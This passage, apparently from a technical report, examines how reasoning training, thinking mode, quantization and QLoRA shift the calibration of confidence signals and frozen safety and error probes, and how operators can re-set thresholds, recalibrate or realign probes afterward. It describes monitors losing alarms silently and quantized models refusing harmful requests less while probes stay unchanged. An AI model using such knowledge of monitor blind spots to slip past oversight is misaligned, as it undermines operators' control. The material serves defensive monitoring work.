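Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found something similar for the confidence a model states in words. They fine-tuned a base model on reasoning traces from its reasoning version. With the traces unchanged, the student's stated confidence was nearly as badly calibrated as the original model's. When they replaced the confidence in each trace with a probe's estimate, ECE on new datasets fell from 0.542 to 0.113. The student learns whatever confidence is in its training text,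 so an operator should expect a distilled model to inherit the traces' miscalibration.

### Thinking mode in Qwen3

Tao and colleagues compared token probabilities from Qwen3 base models and their post-trained versions on MMLU-Pro, running each post-trained version with and without its thinking mode.

| Size | ECE: base | ECE: no thinking | ECE: thinking | AUROC: base | AUROC: no thinking | AUROC: thinking |
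| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 0.546 | 0.579 | 0.375 | 0.575 | 0.570 | 0.713 |
| 1.7B | 0.435 | 0.539 | 0.224 | 0.560 | 0.616 | 0.786 |
| 4B | 0.324 | 0.418 | 0.142 | 0.573 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| 8B | 0.310 | 0.363 | 0.072 | 0.565 | 0.572 | 0.785 |
| 14B | 0.270 | 0.292 | 0.090 | 0.595 | 0.700 | 0.809 |

Tao and colleagues write that post-training lowered ECE for all three confidence signals they tested, but in their table, ECE for token probabilities rose at every model size. That increase agrees with the studies of instruction tuning, where confidence rose faster than accuracy. AUROC mostly improved.

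Thinking improved both measures at every size. But the last two columns of each group compare the same weights in two modes, so they show the effect of writing out the reasoning, not the effect of reasoning training. Most of the improvement in ECE comes from higher accuracy. For the 8B model, accuracy rose from 59% to 84%, while the implied mean confidence fell only from 95% to 91%.

The thinking results may also be too favorable, because Tao and colleagues dropped responses from which they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence, 17% on average across all models. Reasoning models in particular often ran out of tokens before answering, probably more often on hard questions.

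For an operator, turning on thinking mode amounts to a model update, even though the weights don't change. There is no reason to expect a threshold set in one mode to suit the other.

Some reasoning models are underconfident instead. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning answered 91.5% of the questions correctly but had an ECE of 0.219. With so few wrong answers, most of that error must come from correct answers whose token probabilities were too low.

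### Where to read in a long chain

Average log-probability over the whole response is a poor measure of a reasoning model's uncertainty about its answer, because the reasoning can be much longer than the answer. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 10-token answer. If the probability of each answer token drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the average falls by only 10 × 0.59/5,010 ≈ 0.0012. Averaging over the answer alone is also unreliable, because the answer often repeats a conclusion from the reasoning, and the copied tokens can have high probability even when the conclusion is wrong.

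How uncertainty changes along the reasoning chain is more useful than its average over the whole chain. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) computes several uncertainty measures, including entropy, at every token. It summarises each measure by its average in the early, middle and late parts of the chain, its slope, and how well a straight line fits it. It then uses a logistic regression on these features to predict whether the final answer is right. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the regression's AUROC was 0.786 on GSM8K and 0.672 on a set of logic puzzles, compared with 0.703 and 0.615 for a measure that averages over the chain. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less linearly in correct chains than in incorrect ones.

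This kind of monitor can work before the model has finished, with an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K from only the first 300 tokens. But the classifier is trained on graded answers from one model and one dataset, so an update to the model can make its weights outdated, as it can a probe's. An update that changes how long the model reasons would also shift the boundaries between the early, middle and late parts of its reasoning.

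Measuring uncertainty at a few selected positions in a reasoning chain can work better than measuring it over the whole chain. In preliminary experiments, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used a probe to estimate the final answer at each position. The entropy of that estimate at five selected positions gave an AUROC 9% better than the best whole-chain measure.

For probes on hidden states, the end of the reasoning is much better than the start. Zhang and colleagues tested how well the probability that their probe gave to the correct answer predicted whether the model would write that answer:

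| Task, true-or-false version | Instruct model, before → after reasoning | R1-Distill, before → after reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-step deduction (MuseD) | 0.57 → 0.85 | 0.53 → 0.88 |
| Logic puzzles (Zebra) | 0.55 → 0.86 | 0.51 → 0.62 |
| MATH | 0.59 → 0.70 | 0.57 → 0.90 |

The score uses the correct answer, which an operator wouldn't have, so a monitor would not achieve these AUROCs. They do show that the hidden state before reasoning is only weakly related to whether a reasoning model will succeed.

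Zhang and colleagues also gave the instruct model reasoning written by R1-Distill. The instruct model's hidden states then resembled R1-Distill's more than its own usual ones, so the text influenced them more than the weights did. An update therefore changes the input to a frozen probe at the end of the reasoning in two ways, through new weights and a new style of reasoning. An operator can separate these effects by running the old model over the new model's text. If the probe also fails on the old model's hidden states, the new text is enough to explain the failure.

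Xi and colleagues give the best evidence on probes that detect a reasoning model's own errors. They trained a probe on the last token before the answer, using 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, and tested it on three other sets of factual questions as well. For Qwen3 14B:

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
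| NQ-Open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Giving every answer the same confidence couldn't achieve this, because accuracy varies from 7% to 73%. The probe also ranked answers better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.913 versus 0.812 on EntityQuestions. On MATH-500, the probe could still rank answers, but its probabilities were unreliable.

The best layers were 60% to 65% of the way through the network, and performance on new datasets declined towards the output, which agrees with the earlier advice to avoid the top layers. The token position is less reassuring, because Laubrock found that probes lost the most performance just before the model answers.

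The probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer. When Xi and colleagues compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, its AUROC fell to 0.650. After reasoning training, a frozen probe of this kind could therefore keep flagging questions that the new model can answer. Xi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model and didn't test this. But they did have to choose the probe's layer again when they raised the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.5. For one of their two models, the best layer moved from 20 to 24 even though the weights hadn't changed.

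## Quantization

Quantization usually disturbs a monitor less than further training does. In language models, 8-bit formats have had very little effect on confidence scores or frozen probes. At 4 bits, frozen harm probes still rank requests about as well as before, but about one in six multiple-choice answers changes in models with up to 8 billion parameters. None of the hidden-state studies described here tested a probe for wrong answers, and they provide little evidence about whether an old threshold still works.

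### How rounding reaches the scores

Suppose a group of weights runs from −0.8 to 0.7. Four bits allow 16 levels, so the levels are 0.1 apart and rounding moves a weight by at most 0.05. Eight bits allow 256 levels, which makes the steps and the errors 17 times smaller. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) measured the same ratio in simulated quantized copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where the rounding errors were 10.7% as large as the weights at 4 bits and 0.6% at 8 bits.

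After quantization, a layer that computed Wx computes Wx + Ex, where E is the matrix of rounding errors in the weights. As with an adapter, the average of Ex shifts every probe score equally, and variation around that average can change the order of the scores. The errors also pass through later layers and alter the logits.

The effect of a logit error depends on how close the decision was. Suppose quantization lowers the top answer's logit by 0.3 and raises the runner-up's by 0.3:

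| | Logit gap, before → after | Probability of the original answer, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident answer | 5.0 → 4.4 | 0.993 → 0.988 |
| Close answer | 0.4 → −0.2 | 0.60 → 0.45 |

A quantization error that hardly affects one answer can flip another whose top two logits are closer together. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. If the gap between the top two logits is γ, the top answer can't change as long as every logit moves by less than γ/2.

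Monitors that read output probabilities can handle this fairly well. The new answer in the second row has a probability of only 0.55, so the monitor would still flag it as doubtful. But larger errors can make an uncertain answer look confident without changing it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the option probabilities go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.95 and 0.05.

### What each method tries to preserve

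Round-to-nearest treats each weight separately. GPTQ instead tries to preserve each layer's output on sample text, by minimising

‖WX − ŴX‖²

where X holds the layer's inputs on that text and Ŵ the rounded weights. It rounds the weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the errors so far. Suppose two weights are both 0.14, the levels are 0.1 apart, and the two inputs are always equal in the sample text. Round-to-nearest gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 instead of 0.28. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.1, raises the second to 0.18 to compensate, and rounds that to 0.2. The total is 0.3, so the error falls from 0.08 to 0.02. On text where only the second input is active, though, GPTQ's error is 0.06 and round-to-nearest's is 0.04.

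AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) reduces rounding error in the weights that multiply the largest activations. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down to match. For example, if weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, a weight of 0.14 becomes 0.1, an error of 0.04. Doubling the weight first gives 0.28, which rounds to 0.3. Since the input is halved, this is equivalent to using a weight of 0.15 on the original input, so the error falls to 0.01.

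Some methods also round the activations, the values that pass between layers. W8A8, for example, means 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Activations are difficult to round because a few are much larger than the rest. If most values lie between −1 and 1 but one reaches 60, the 256 levels are 0.24 apart and the ordinary values lose most of their detail. SmoothQuant reduces the problem by moving part of the activations' scale into the weights.

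None of these objectives refers to the model's output probabilities or to whether its answers are correct.

### Confidence in older models and in Qwen3

In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) used GPTQ to quantize BLOOM, OPT, LLaMA and Mistral models to 4 bits. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, the probability of the correct ending fell from 56.8% to 53.7% for LLaMA 7B, and by 0.6 to 1.4 points for the three other models of similar size. The average confidence in the chosen ending changed by at most 0.3 points and stayed above 96%, so an operator who tracked only that average would have seen almost no change.

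Calibration error tended to rise after quantization. It rose by 4 points for LLaMA on HellaSwag, but fell for some small models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

Proskurina and colleagues also found that quantization changed confidence most where it was already low. The softmax alone could explain this. With two options, a small change in log-odds moves a probability p by about p(1 − p) times that change. The multiplier is 0.24 at p = 0.60 but only 0.007 at p = 0.993. So the finding doesn't show that quantization does more damage inside the model on uncertain questions than on others.

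Tao and colleagues tested newer models, comparing Qwen3 with its quantized versions on MMLU-Pro. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format, and AWQ usually stores weights in 4 bits. These are the results for token probabilities:

| Model | Format | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | FP8 | 24.8% → 25.0% | 0.579 → 0.583 | 0.570 → 0.570 |
| 1.7B | FP8 | 39.9% → 39.5% | 0.539 → 0.540 | 0.616 → 0.612 |
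| 4B | FP8 | 52.9% → 53.0% | 0.418 → 0.417 | 0.654 → 0.652 |
| 8B | FP8 | 58.7% → 58.8% | 0.363 → 0.361 | 0.572 → 0.571 |
| 14B | FP8 | 63.2% → 63.0% | 0.292 → 0.291 | 0.700 → 0.699 |
| 14B | AWQ | 63.2% → 61.5% | 0.292 → 0.319 | 0.700 → 0.695 |
| 32B | AWQ | 69.7% → 71.1% | 0.149 → 0.135 | 0.688 → 0.676 |

Tao and colleagues conclude that quantization makes uncertainty estimates mildly worse, more noticeably in smaller models. Their token-probability results are weak evidence for the link to model size. No FP8 version lost more than 0.004 of AUROC, and the larger changes came with AWQ, which they list only for the two biggest models. The link is a little clearer when a second model judges uncertainty from the answer's wording. FP8 lowered that signal's AUROC by 0.014 for the 0.6B model and 0.002 for the 8B model, and raised it by 0.010 for the 14B model.

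The lower ECE of the 32B model reflects higher accuracy. Adding ECE to accuracy gives a mean confidence of 84.6% both before and after.

Tao and colleagues also measured how often ten more sampled answers contradicted the first, the closest of their signals to semantic entropy. With FP8, the AUROC of this signal stayed the same or rose by up to 0.016. Its ECE fell at all five model sizes, by 0.006 to 0.023, probably because the samples disagreed slightly more and the models had been overconfident. The answers were multiple-choice, which makes them easy to compare, so results might differ for longer answers.

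### Choosing sample text to preserve doubt

Papers on quantization call the sample text "calibration data", but they use "calibration" in a different sense from the one used so far. The quantizer uses this text to measure typical activations, and the procedure does not match confidence to accuracy.

Yang and colleagues asked whether the choice of sample text can preserve the original model's doubts. They used the full-precision model to score candidate questions by

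doubt = 1 − (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of its top two options. They mixed the most doubtful questions with generic text and ran GPTQ as usual. The tests covered eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on nine datasets, all at 4 bits.

One of the datasets was SQuAD 2.0, where the model decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The table shows how closely the quantized models matched the originals. The recipes in the last three rows use 128 samples each.

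| Sample text for GPTQ | Decisions unchanged | Change in the share judged answerable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia text | 74.5% | 22.7 points |
| Random questions and answers | 82.7% | 13.5 points |
| 50% doubtful questions | 81.4% | 16.0 points |
| 75% doubtful questions | 85.0% | 10.0 points |
| 100% doubtful questions | 80.8% | 16.6 points |

Llama 3.2 1B has a large effect on these averages. Without it, the share of unchanged decisions for the 75% recipe rises to 93.6%, which implies that only 24% of its decisions stayed the same. Several other ways of choosing the questions then come within one percentage point of the 75% recipe, so the recipe's exact proportions matter little. Wikipedia text still does worse, because even if all the 1B model's decisions had changed, the other seven models would have kept at most 85% of theirs on average.

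The 75% recipe did not help on six ordinary multiple-choice datasets, where it preserved 81.8% of answers, fewer than the milder recipes. NF4 preserved the most, at 86.4%. This 4-bit format needs no sample text, and its unevenly spaced levels suit weights with a bell-shaped distribution.

Yang and colleagues explain the difference with a bound. Let r be the share of doubtful questions in the sample text and θ their share in real use. If the doubtful and generic examples don't overlap, the average preservation losses on the two mixtures differ by at most |θ − r|. This suggests matching the sample text to the questions that users ask. But the bound limits only the difference between the two losses, and both could still be large, so they present it as a design principle, not a way to predict the best mixture.

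Preserving a model's uncertainty during quantization helps an error monitor's old threshold stay valid, but a model that was confidently wrong before quantization should remain so afterward. Yang and colleagues also found that quantization often lowered confidence in correct multiple-choice answers while confidence in wrong ones stayed high. That would make errors harder to detect, but their metrics don't include AUROC, so the size of the loss is unknown.

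Temperature scaling can't restore answers that have changed. In the tests on ordinary multiple-choice questions, it left agreement with the original models at 82.45% and moved the option probabilities further from those of the original models. More flexible corrections raised accuracy but reduced agreement.

### Does quantization reorder self-knowledge?

*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that quantization changes which subjects a model monitors well. Cacioli ran Llama 3 8B Instruct in two formats, 16-bit and Q5_K_M (roughly five bits per weight), on 3,000 trivia questions, and measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

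The main measure is the M-ratio, meta-d′/d′. The denominator, d′, measures how well the model performs the task. The numerator, meta-d′, is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the observed link between confidence and correctness. A ratio of 1 means confidence separates right from wrong answers as well as the model's task performance allows.

| Subject | Questions | M-ratio, 16-bit → 5-bit | AUROC, 16-bit → 5-bit |
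| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arts | 847 | 1.54 → 0.61 | 0.680 → 0.710 |
| History | 956 | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.672 → 0.669 |
| Geography | 581 | 0.80 → 1.21 | 0.668 → 0.629 |
| Science | 616 | 1.44 → 1.35 | 0.643 → 0.619 |

Arts drops from first to last when the subjects are ranked by M-ratio, but their order stays the same when they are ranked by AUROC. Cacioli therefore narrows the claim in the paper, attributing the reordering to the ratio and not to the underlying ability to separate right from wrong answers.

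The evidence for even the narrower claim is weak. As Cacioli acknowledges, the M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) is unstable when d′ is small, and here d′ ranged from 0.37 to 0.89. If meta-d′ is 0.5, lowering d′ from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the ratio from 1.0 to 1.67. In a related comparison of two fine-tuned versions of the model, the 95% interval for the difference in meta-d′ on science questions ran from −0.46 to 0.42, which is wider than any change between the formats.

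Four subjects are also too few for a meaningful rank correlation. Cacioli reports a correlation of 0.00 between the two M-ratio rankings, but the published ranks give −0.20. The correlation of 1.00 for AUROC is also weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of four subjects would match exactly one time in 24. In the 16-bit format, the AUROCs for history and geography differ by only 0.004, and each has a standard error of about 0.02.

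Cacioli made this comparison after a planned fine-tuning experiment failed, and the evaluation sampled answers at temperature 1. Running the 16-bit model twice with different seeds would show how much of the change comes from sampling. Until someone does that, the study is a reason to check AUROC separately for important subjects, but it isn't evidence that quantization changes how subjects rank.

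### When calibration improves

*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) found that quantization sometimes improves calibration. It studied vision-language models such as CLIP, which match an image to one of several captions rather than generate text. ECE fell in nearly 40% of 20,160 test runs with 8-bit weights and activations, and both ECE and accuracy improved in 8.5% of the runs.

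Many of the better results came from methods that retrain the model while quantizing it. These methods lowered ECE by 5% on average. Rounding the text half of the model without retraining nearly doubled ECE. CLIP multiplies the similarity between image and caption by a learned number before the softmax, and that number no longer suits the similarities after rounding.

Retuning this one number brought the average ECE of fully quantized models to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the originals. The comparison gives the quantized models an advantage, because the originals kept the scale from their first training.

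Bouguerra and colleagues suggest that rounding noise reduces overconfidence, especially in models trained on carefully selected data. This is hard to accept because their plots show that those models started out underconfident, so reducing their confidence further should have raised ECE.

Yang and colleagues found a similar mix in 4-bit language models. For six representative methods, ECE got worse in 58% to 67% of model-dataset combinations, and accuracy fell in 76% to 85%. ECE therefore improves fairly often after quantization, but a lower ECE doesn't mean that the monitor detects more errors.

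### Frozen probes on quantized models

Duan provides the broadest evidence on hidden states, from the same four safety monitors and two chat models as in the LoRA tests. The quantization part has 840 cells:

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
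| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The losses from quantization were small at every layer tested. Duan's explanation is that quantization aims to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. The 840 cells come from only seven quantized models, so the evidence is narrower than that number suggests. GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8 were available only for Qwen2.5 7B.

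QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantized model, here one in NF4 format. It caused more big drops than ordinary LoRA (54% compared with 43%), and Duan concludes that adapting a quantized model is riskier than quantizing alone. The comparison with quantizing alone is clear, but the difference between QLoRA and LoRA could come partly or entirely from the training data, because both QLoRA adapters were trained on safety data while the LoRA figure averages safety, privacy and general adapters.

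An operator should treat a QLoRA update as fine-tuning. Switching the adapter off restores only the quantized base model, so a probe trained on the unquantized model would still read slightly different hidden states.

A smaller result agrees with Duan's. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) found that the separation of harm-related concepts in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct changed by at most 4.4% across 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision. In the earlier worked example, shrinking the gap by 4.4% would lower AUROC from 0.921 to 0.912.

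### A small rotation and a moved threshold

Varshney tested whether quantization turns a model's refusal direction, the difference between its average hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts. Two estimates of this direction differ by chance even in one unchanged model, so a cosine means little without knowing how large that chance difference is. For two estimates from separate halves of the prompts, Varshney derives

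expected cosine ≈ 1/(1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of prompts per class, d is the length of the hidden state, and ρ is the distance between the class averages, measured in standard deviations of one coordinate. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at the layer with the largest separation, ρ was 61 and d was 1,536. With 89 prompts per class, κ is about 218 and the expected cosine is 0.982.

The 8-bit direction had a cosine of 0.9999 with the original, so Varshney detected no movement. At 4 bits the cosine was 0.965. Directions estimated from two halves of the data within the 4-bit model had a cosine of 0.980 with each other, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the direction turned more than chance would explain. Varshney also points out that a published cosine of 0.996 for another quantized model can't count as evidence that the direction was preserved, because the study doesn't report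 how many prompts it used.

A detectable rotation can still do little harm to the ranking. In the simple model used earlier for OLMo 3, where hidden states vary equally in all directions, a rotation with a cosine of 0.965 lowers AUROC only from 0.921 to 0.914. This is consistent with the small losses in Duan's results.

Quantization may affect a probe's threshold more than its ranking of answers. In the 4-bit model, the hidden states' component along the refusal direction was about 7% smaller on average. Suppose a probe's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 10 for correct answers and 12 for wrong ones, with the threshold at 12.33. If every score shrinks by 7%, AUROC stays at 0.92, but false alarms fall from 1% to 0.06% and detections from 37% to 10%. The rates fall this much because the scores are far from zero, so a 7% reduction is large relative to their spread.

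Duan doesn't report false-alarm rates at a frozen threshold, so it is unclear how often this happens. Shire and Kim describe a related result from a concurrent submission on compressed models. A frozen harm probe with a fixed threshold flagged fewer prompts after 2:4 pruning, which sets two of every four weights to zero. Pruning differs from quantization, but operators would likewise lose alarms without warning.

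### A stable probe on a changed model

Quantization can change a model's behavior even when a probe's scores stay about the same. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found quantized models that maintained their output quality but refused harmful requests much less reliably. According to Varshney's summary, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points at 4 bits. Four standard probes failed to distinguish the models with weakened refusals from the others. The submission that Shire and Kim describe similarly concluded that a harm probe's unchanged AUROC doesn't show that the compressed model still refuses.

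This doesn't contradict Duan, whose harmfulness probe only has to classify the prompt. An error probe is more vulnerable because quantization can also change which answers are wrong. Some of the new errors will fall on questions where the model was already close to giving a different answer, and a good probe would probably have given those a high alarm score before quantization. That is a reason to hope the probe will still rank answers well, but none of these studies measured it.

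### Spot checks for a quantized deployment

Duan recommends quick spot checks after quantization, because a few probes did lose at least 0.05 of AUROC. For an uncertainty monitor, a reasonable set of checks is:

1. Test the exact model file and serving software that users will get. The SQuAD results show that two 4-bit GPTQ versions of the same model can differ a great deal when their sample text differs.
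2. Run graded questions through both models, count the changed answers and regrade them. The set should include borderline and unanswerable questions, where changes are most likely.
3. Give both models the same finished answers and compare the monitor's scores in pairs.
4. Using the quantized model's own graded answers, measure AUROC, and count false alarms and detections at the old threshold.

The third check needs no labels, and changed answers can't affect it because both models score the same text. Varshney recommends regressing the quantized model's scores on the original ones. If the points lie close to a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept other than 0, the scores have all shifted by about the same amount. A slope other than 1 means the scores have stretched or shrunk, and wide scatter means their order has changed.

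Resetting the threshold fixes some of these problems much better than others. In Varshney's simulation, a large shift lowered accuracy at a fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550 without changing AUROC, and a new threshold recovered 91% of the loss. When the signal became weaker relative to the noise, a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the loss.

Perplexity on ordinary text cannot replace these checks. Varshney cites another study by Duan in which 7-bit quantization improved perplexity but degraded 18.7% of the active features in a sparse autoencoder. A probe that relies on one of those features could get worse even though the model appears to predict text slightly better.

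## Repairing a monitor after an update

When an update has only shifted a monitor's scores, a new threshold is usually enough to restore the false-alarm rate. Monitors that no longer rank answers well need more demanding repairs. Nearly all the measurements come from harm monitors, whose labels stay valid after an update. The steps are the same for an uncertainty monitor, but most of them require freshly graded answers.

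| Repair | What an uncertainty monitor needs | What it can restore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-set the threshold | Correct answers from the new model | False-alarm rate |
| Re-estimate feature means and variances | Right and wrong answers in the proportions of the probe's training set | False-alarm rate, approximately |
| Recalibrate probabilities | Graded answers, both right and wrong | Probability scale |
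| Map new hidden states to the old space | The same texts run through both models, without grades | Ranking |
| Use an anchor-based probe | Anchor texts run through the new model, without grades | Ranking |
| Retrain the probe | A hundred or more graded answers | Ranking |

Re-setting the threshold and recalibrating work for any signal, including entropy and P(True). The other repairs apply only to probes on hidden states.

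### Re-setting the threshold

The operator runs a stored set of reference examples through the updated model, scores them with the frozen monitor and picks the lowest threshold that flags no more than the target share of them. The operator must have kept the examples themselves, because their old scores measure only the old model.

Shire and Kim tested this on the nine cells of their first phase, using 1,000 stored harmless prompts. The average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Fresh prompts from the same source worked equally well. A single re-set is less exact, because with 1,000 examples the true false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points around the 1% target.

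Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore the old detection rate. After the Mistral update that raised false alarms fifteen-fold, the monitor caught 35% of harmful prompts with the reset threshold, down from 40% before the update. In the cells without Mistral, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

The reference examples also have to resemble the ones the operator used to choose the original threshold. According to Shire and Kim's summary, *The base case* found that resetting the threshold on inputs from a different population left the false-alarm rate off target.

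One shortcut that avoids the reference set is to choose the threshold that flags the same share of unlabelled traffic as before. This worked in Shire and Kim's tests as long as 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the false-alarm rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and detection fell to between 21% and 32%. This happened because the threshold rose to keep the number of alarms constant even though more of the traffic was harmful.

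For an uncertainty monitor, the model's error rate takes the place of the harmful share, and updates change it all the time. In the earlier worked example, where correct answers score N(0,1) and wrong ones N(2,1), the original threshold flags 4.6% of all answers. Suppose an update changes only the error rate and the operator keeps flagging 4.6%:

| Error rate after the update | New threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
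| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (unchanged) | 2.33 | 1.0% | 37% |
| 5% | 2.01 | 2.2% | 50% |
| 20% | 2.78 | 0.3% | 22% |

The monitor becomes stricter when the model improves and more lenient when the model gets worse, the opposite of what an operator would want.

Another shortcut is to keep the threshold the same number of standard deviations above the average reference score. In Shire and Kim's tests of a detector that scores prompts by similarity, this cut the detection rate to 0.3% or less at most layers of Qwen2.5. On Mistral, it produced 3 to 55 times too many false alarms. Counting the reference examples above a candidate threshold takes little more work and doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution.

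### Re-estimating means and variances

A frozen probe still rescales each hidden-state feature with the old model's mean mⱼ and standard deviation sⱼ:

zⱼ = (hⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ

Replacing the monitor's stored feature means and standard deviations with the new model's values, while keeping the weights, bias and threshold, removes any constant shift that the update adds to the hidden states. It also corrects features that have stretched or shrunk, but it can't undo a rotation of the hidden states.

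When Shire and Kim re-estimated these values on the probe's own training prompts, half of which were harmful, the false-alarm rate returned to between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. Changing only the means produced about three quarters of the improvement on average, but in five of seven updates the improvement was too uncertain to estimate this share reliably. They also describe an anonymous submission on compressed models, in which re-centring a harm probe's inputs recovered most of the detection lost at a fixed threshold.

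How well the repair works depends heavily on the mix of examples. When only 1% of the prompts were harmful, the same repair produced 5 to 10 times as many false alarms as it should have on one dataset and more than 20 times as many on the other. It was worse than doing nothing in eight of nine cells.

In the worked example, if the probe's training set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its average score was 1. A reference set of correct answers has an average of 0. Centring on 0 instead of 1 raises every score by 1, which increases false alarms from 1% to 9% even if the update changed nothing.

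An uncertainty monitor can have this problem even when the sampling is sound. Suppose 30% of the answers in the probe's training set were wrong, and the new model gets only 10% wrong. The average score falls from 0.6 to 0.2 because there are fewer errors. An operator who re-centres on unlabelled answers then raises every score by 0.4, and false alarms rise to 2.7%. To avoid this, the operator has to grade the new answers and weight them so that 30% of the total weight falls on wrong ones. Once the answers are graded, re-setting the threshold is simpler and more accurate, so re-centring is of little use for an uncertainty monitor.

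### Recalibrating probabilities

A threshold decides which answers to flag, but some systems also use the monitor's probability, for example to decide which flagged answers a person should check first. Platt scaling corrects the probability scale with two numbers, a and b, which the operator fits by logistic regression on graded answers:

p̂ = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

Here p is the monitor's old probability of an error, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) and σ is the logistic function. If an update raises every score in the worked example by 0.8, the right values are a = 1 and b = −1.6. A score that used to correspond to a 50% risk then corresponds to 17%. If the model's error rate also falls from 10% to 5%, b has to drop by a further 0.75. Temperature scaling can't make either correction because it has no b.

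Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order as long as a is positive, so it can't repair a monitor that ranks answers badly. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied it to the probabilities that seven models reported. The Brier score fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four models without task-specific training but by at most 0.007 for the three with it, and AUROC hardly changed for any of the seven. A large improvement from Platt scaling means the scale was the main problem. If the Brier score stays poor afterwards, the operator should look at the ranking.

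Even some new probes need recalibration. Wrong answers are usually the minority, and many training recipes give them extra weight. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which uses probes to assess language-model reasoning, treats probe outputs as scores, not probabilities, because this weighting shifts their scale. If 10% of answers are wrong and the recipe gives both classes equal total weight, the probe's log-odds of error are too high by ln 9, and it assigns a 50% probability of error to an answer whose actual risk is 10%.

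Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling because it can fit any non-decreasing step function. It can correct curves that Platt scaling can't, but it also fits noise more easily when there are few wrong answers.

A low ECE after recalibration doesn't prove that a monitor is useful. *Knowing the Store* (2026) recalibrated a model's estimates of whether a memory store covered a question. ECE fell from 0.174 to 0.015 with isotonic regression and to 0.003 with a logistic map. But the store covered only 6% of the questions, so giving every question that same probability would have produced an ECE of zero. The rescaled estimates had a Brier score of 0.0519, only 7% better than the 0.0560 for the constant guess. The scores were still useful for ranking, since flagging 134 of the 588 questions found 24 of the 35 that the store covered.

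### Mapping new hidden states to the old space

If an update has rotated the hidden states, a new threshold won't restore the probe's ranking. The operator can instead learn a map from the new model's hidden states to the old model's, and apply the frozen probe to the result. Fitting the map requires hidden states from both models on the same texts. Let X and Y be the matrices of new and old states, with one row per text and each column centered to have mean zero.

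A ridge map can rotate, stretch and mix the features. It minimises ‖XB − Y‖² + λ‖B‖², which gives

B = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

The penalty λ keeps the entries of B small, so that the map doesn't fit noise. An orthogonal Procrustes map allows only rotations and reflections. It minimises ‖XQ − Y‖² under the condition QᵀQ = I, and the solution comes from a singular value decomposition:

XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, then Q = UVᵀ

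A new hidden state x becomes ȳ + (x − x̄)B or ȳ + (x − x̄)Q, where x̄ is the average new state and ȳ is the average old state. If the update had applied the same rotation to every hidden state, a Procrustes map could undo it exactly, given enough varied texts. With 1,000 texts and 4,096 features, the data leave the map undetermined in many directions.

Neither map needs grades, but the operator must keep either the old model or its hidden states on the fitting texts. For a probe that reads answers, the operator must run both models on the same finished answers, because the answers they generate themselves would differ.

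Duan tested realignment on 216 cells from the study of frozen safety probes. In 105 of them the probe didn't need repair. Realignment repaired all of the other 111, where a repair counts if it recovers at least half of the lost AUROC or restores AUROC above 0.70. The typical recovery was much better than that standard requires:

| Monitor | Cells repaired, out of 54 | Original AUROC | AUROC after realignment |
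| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | 51 | 0.855 | 0.853–0.861 |
| Harmfulness | 27 | 0.951 | 0.954–0.958 |
| High stakes | 24 | not given | not given |
| Refusal | 9 | not given | not given |

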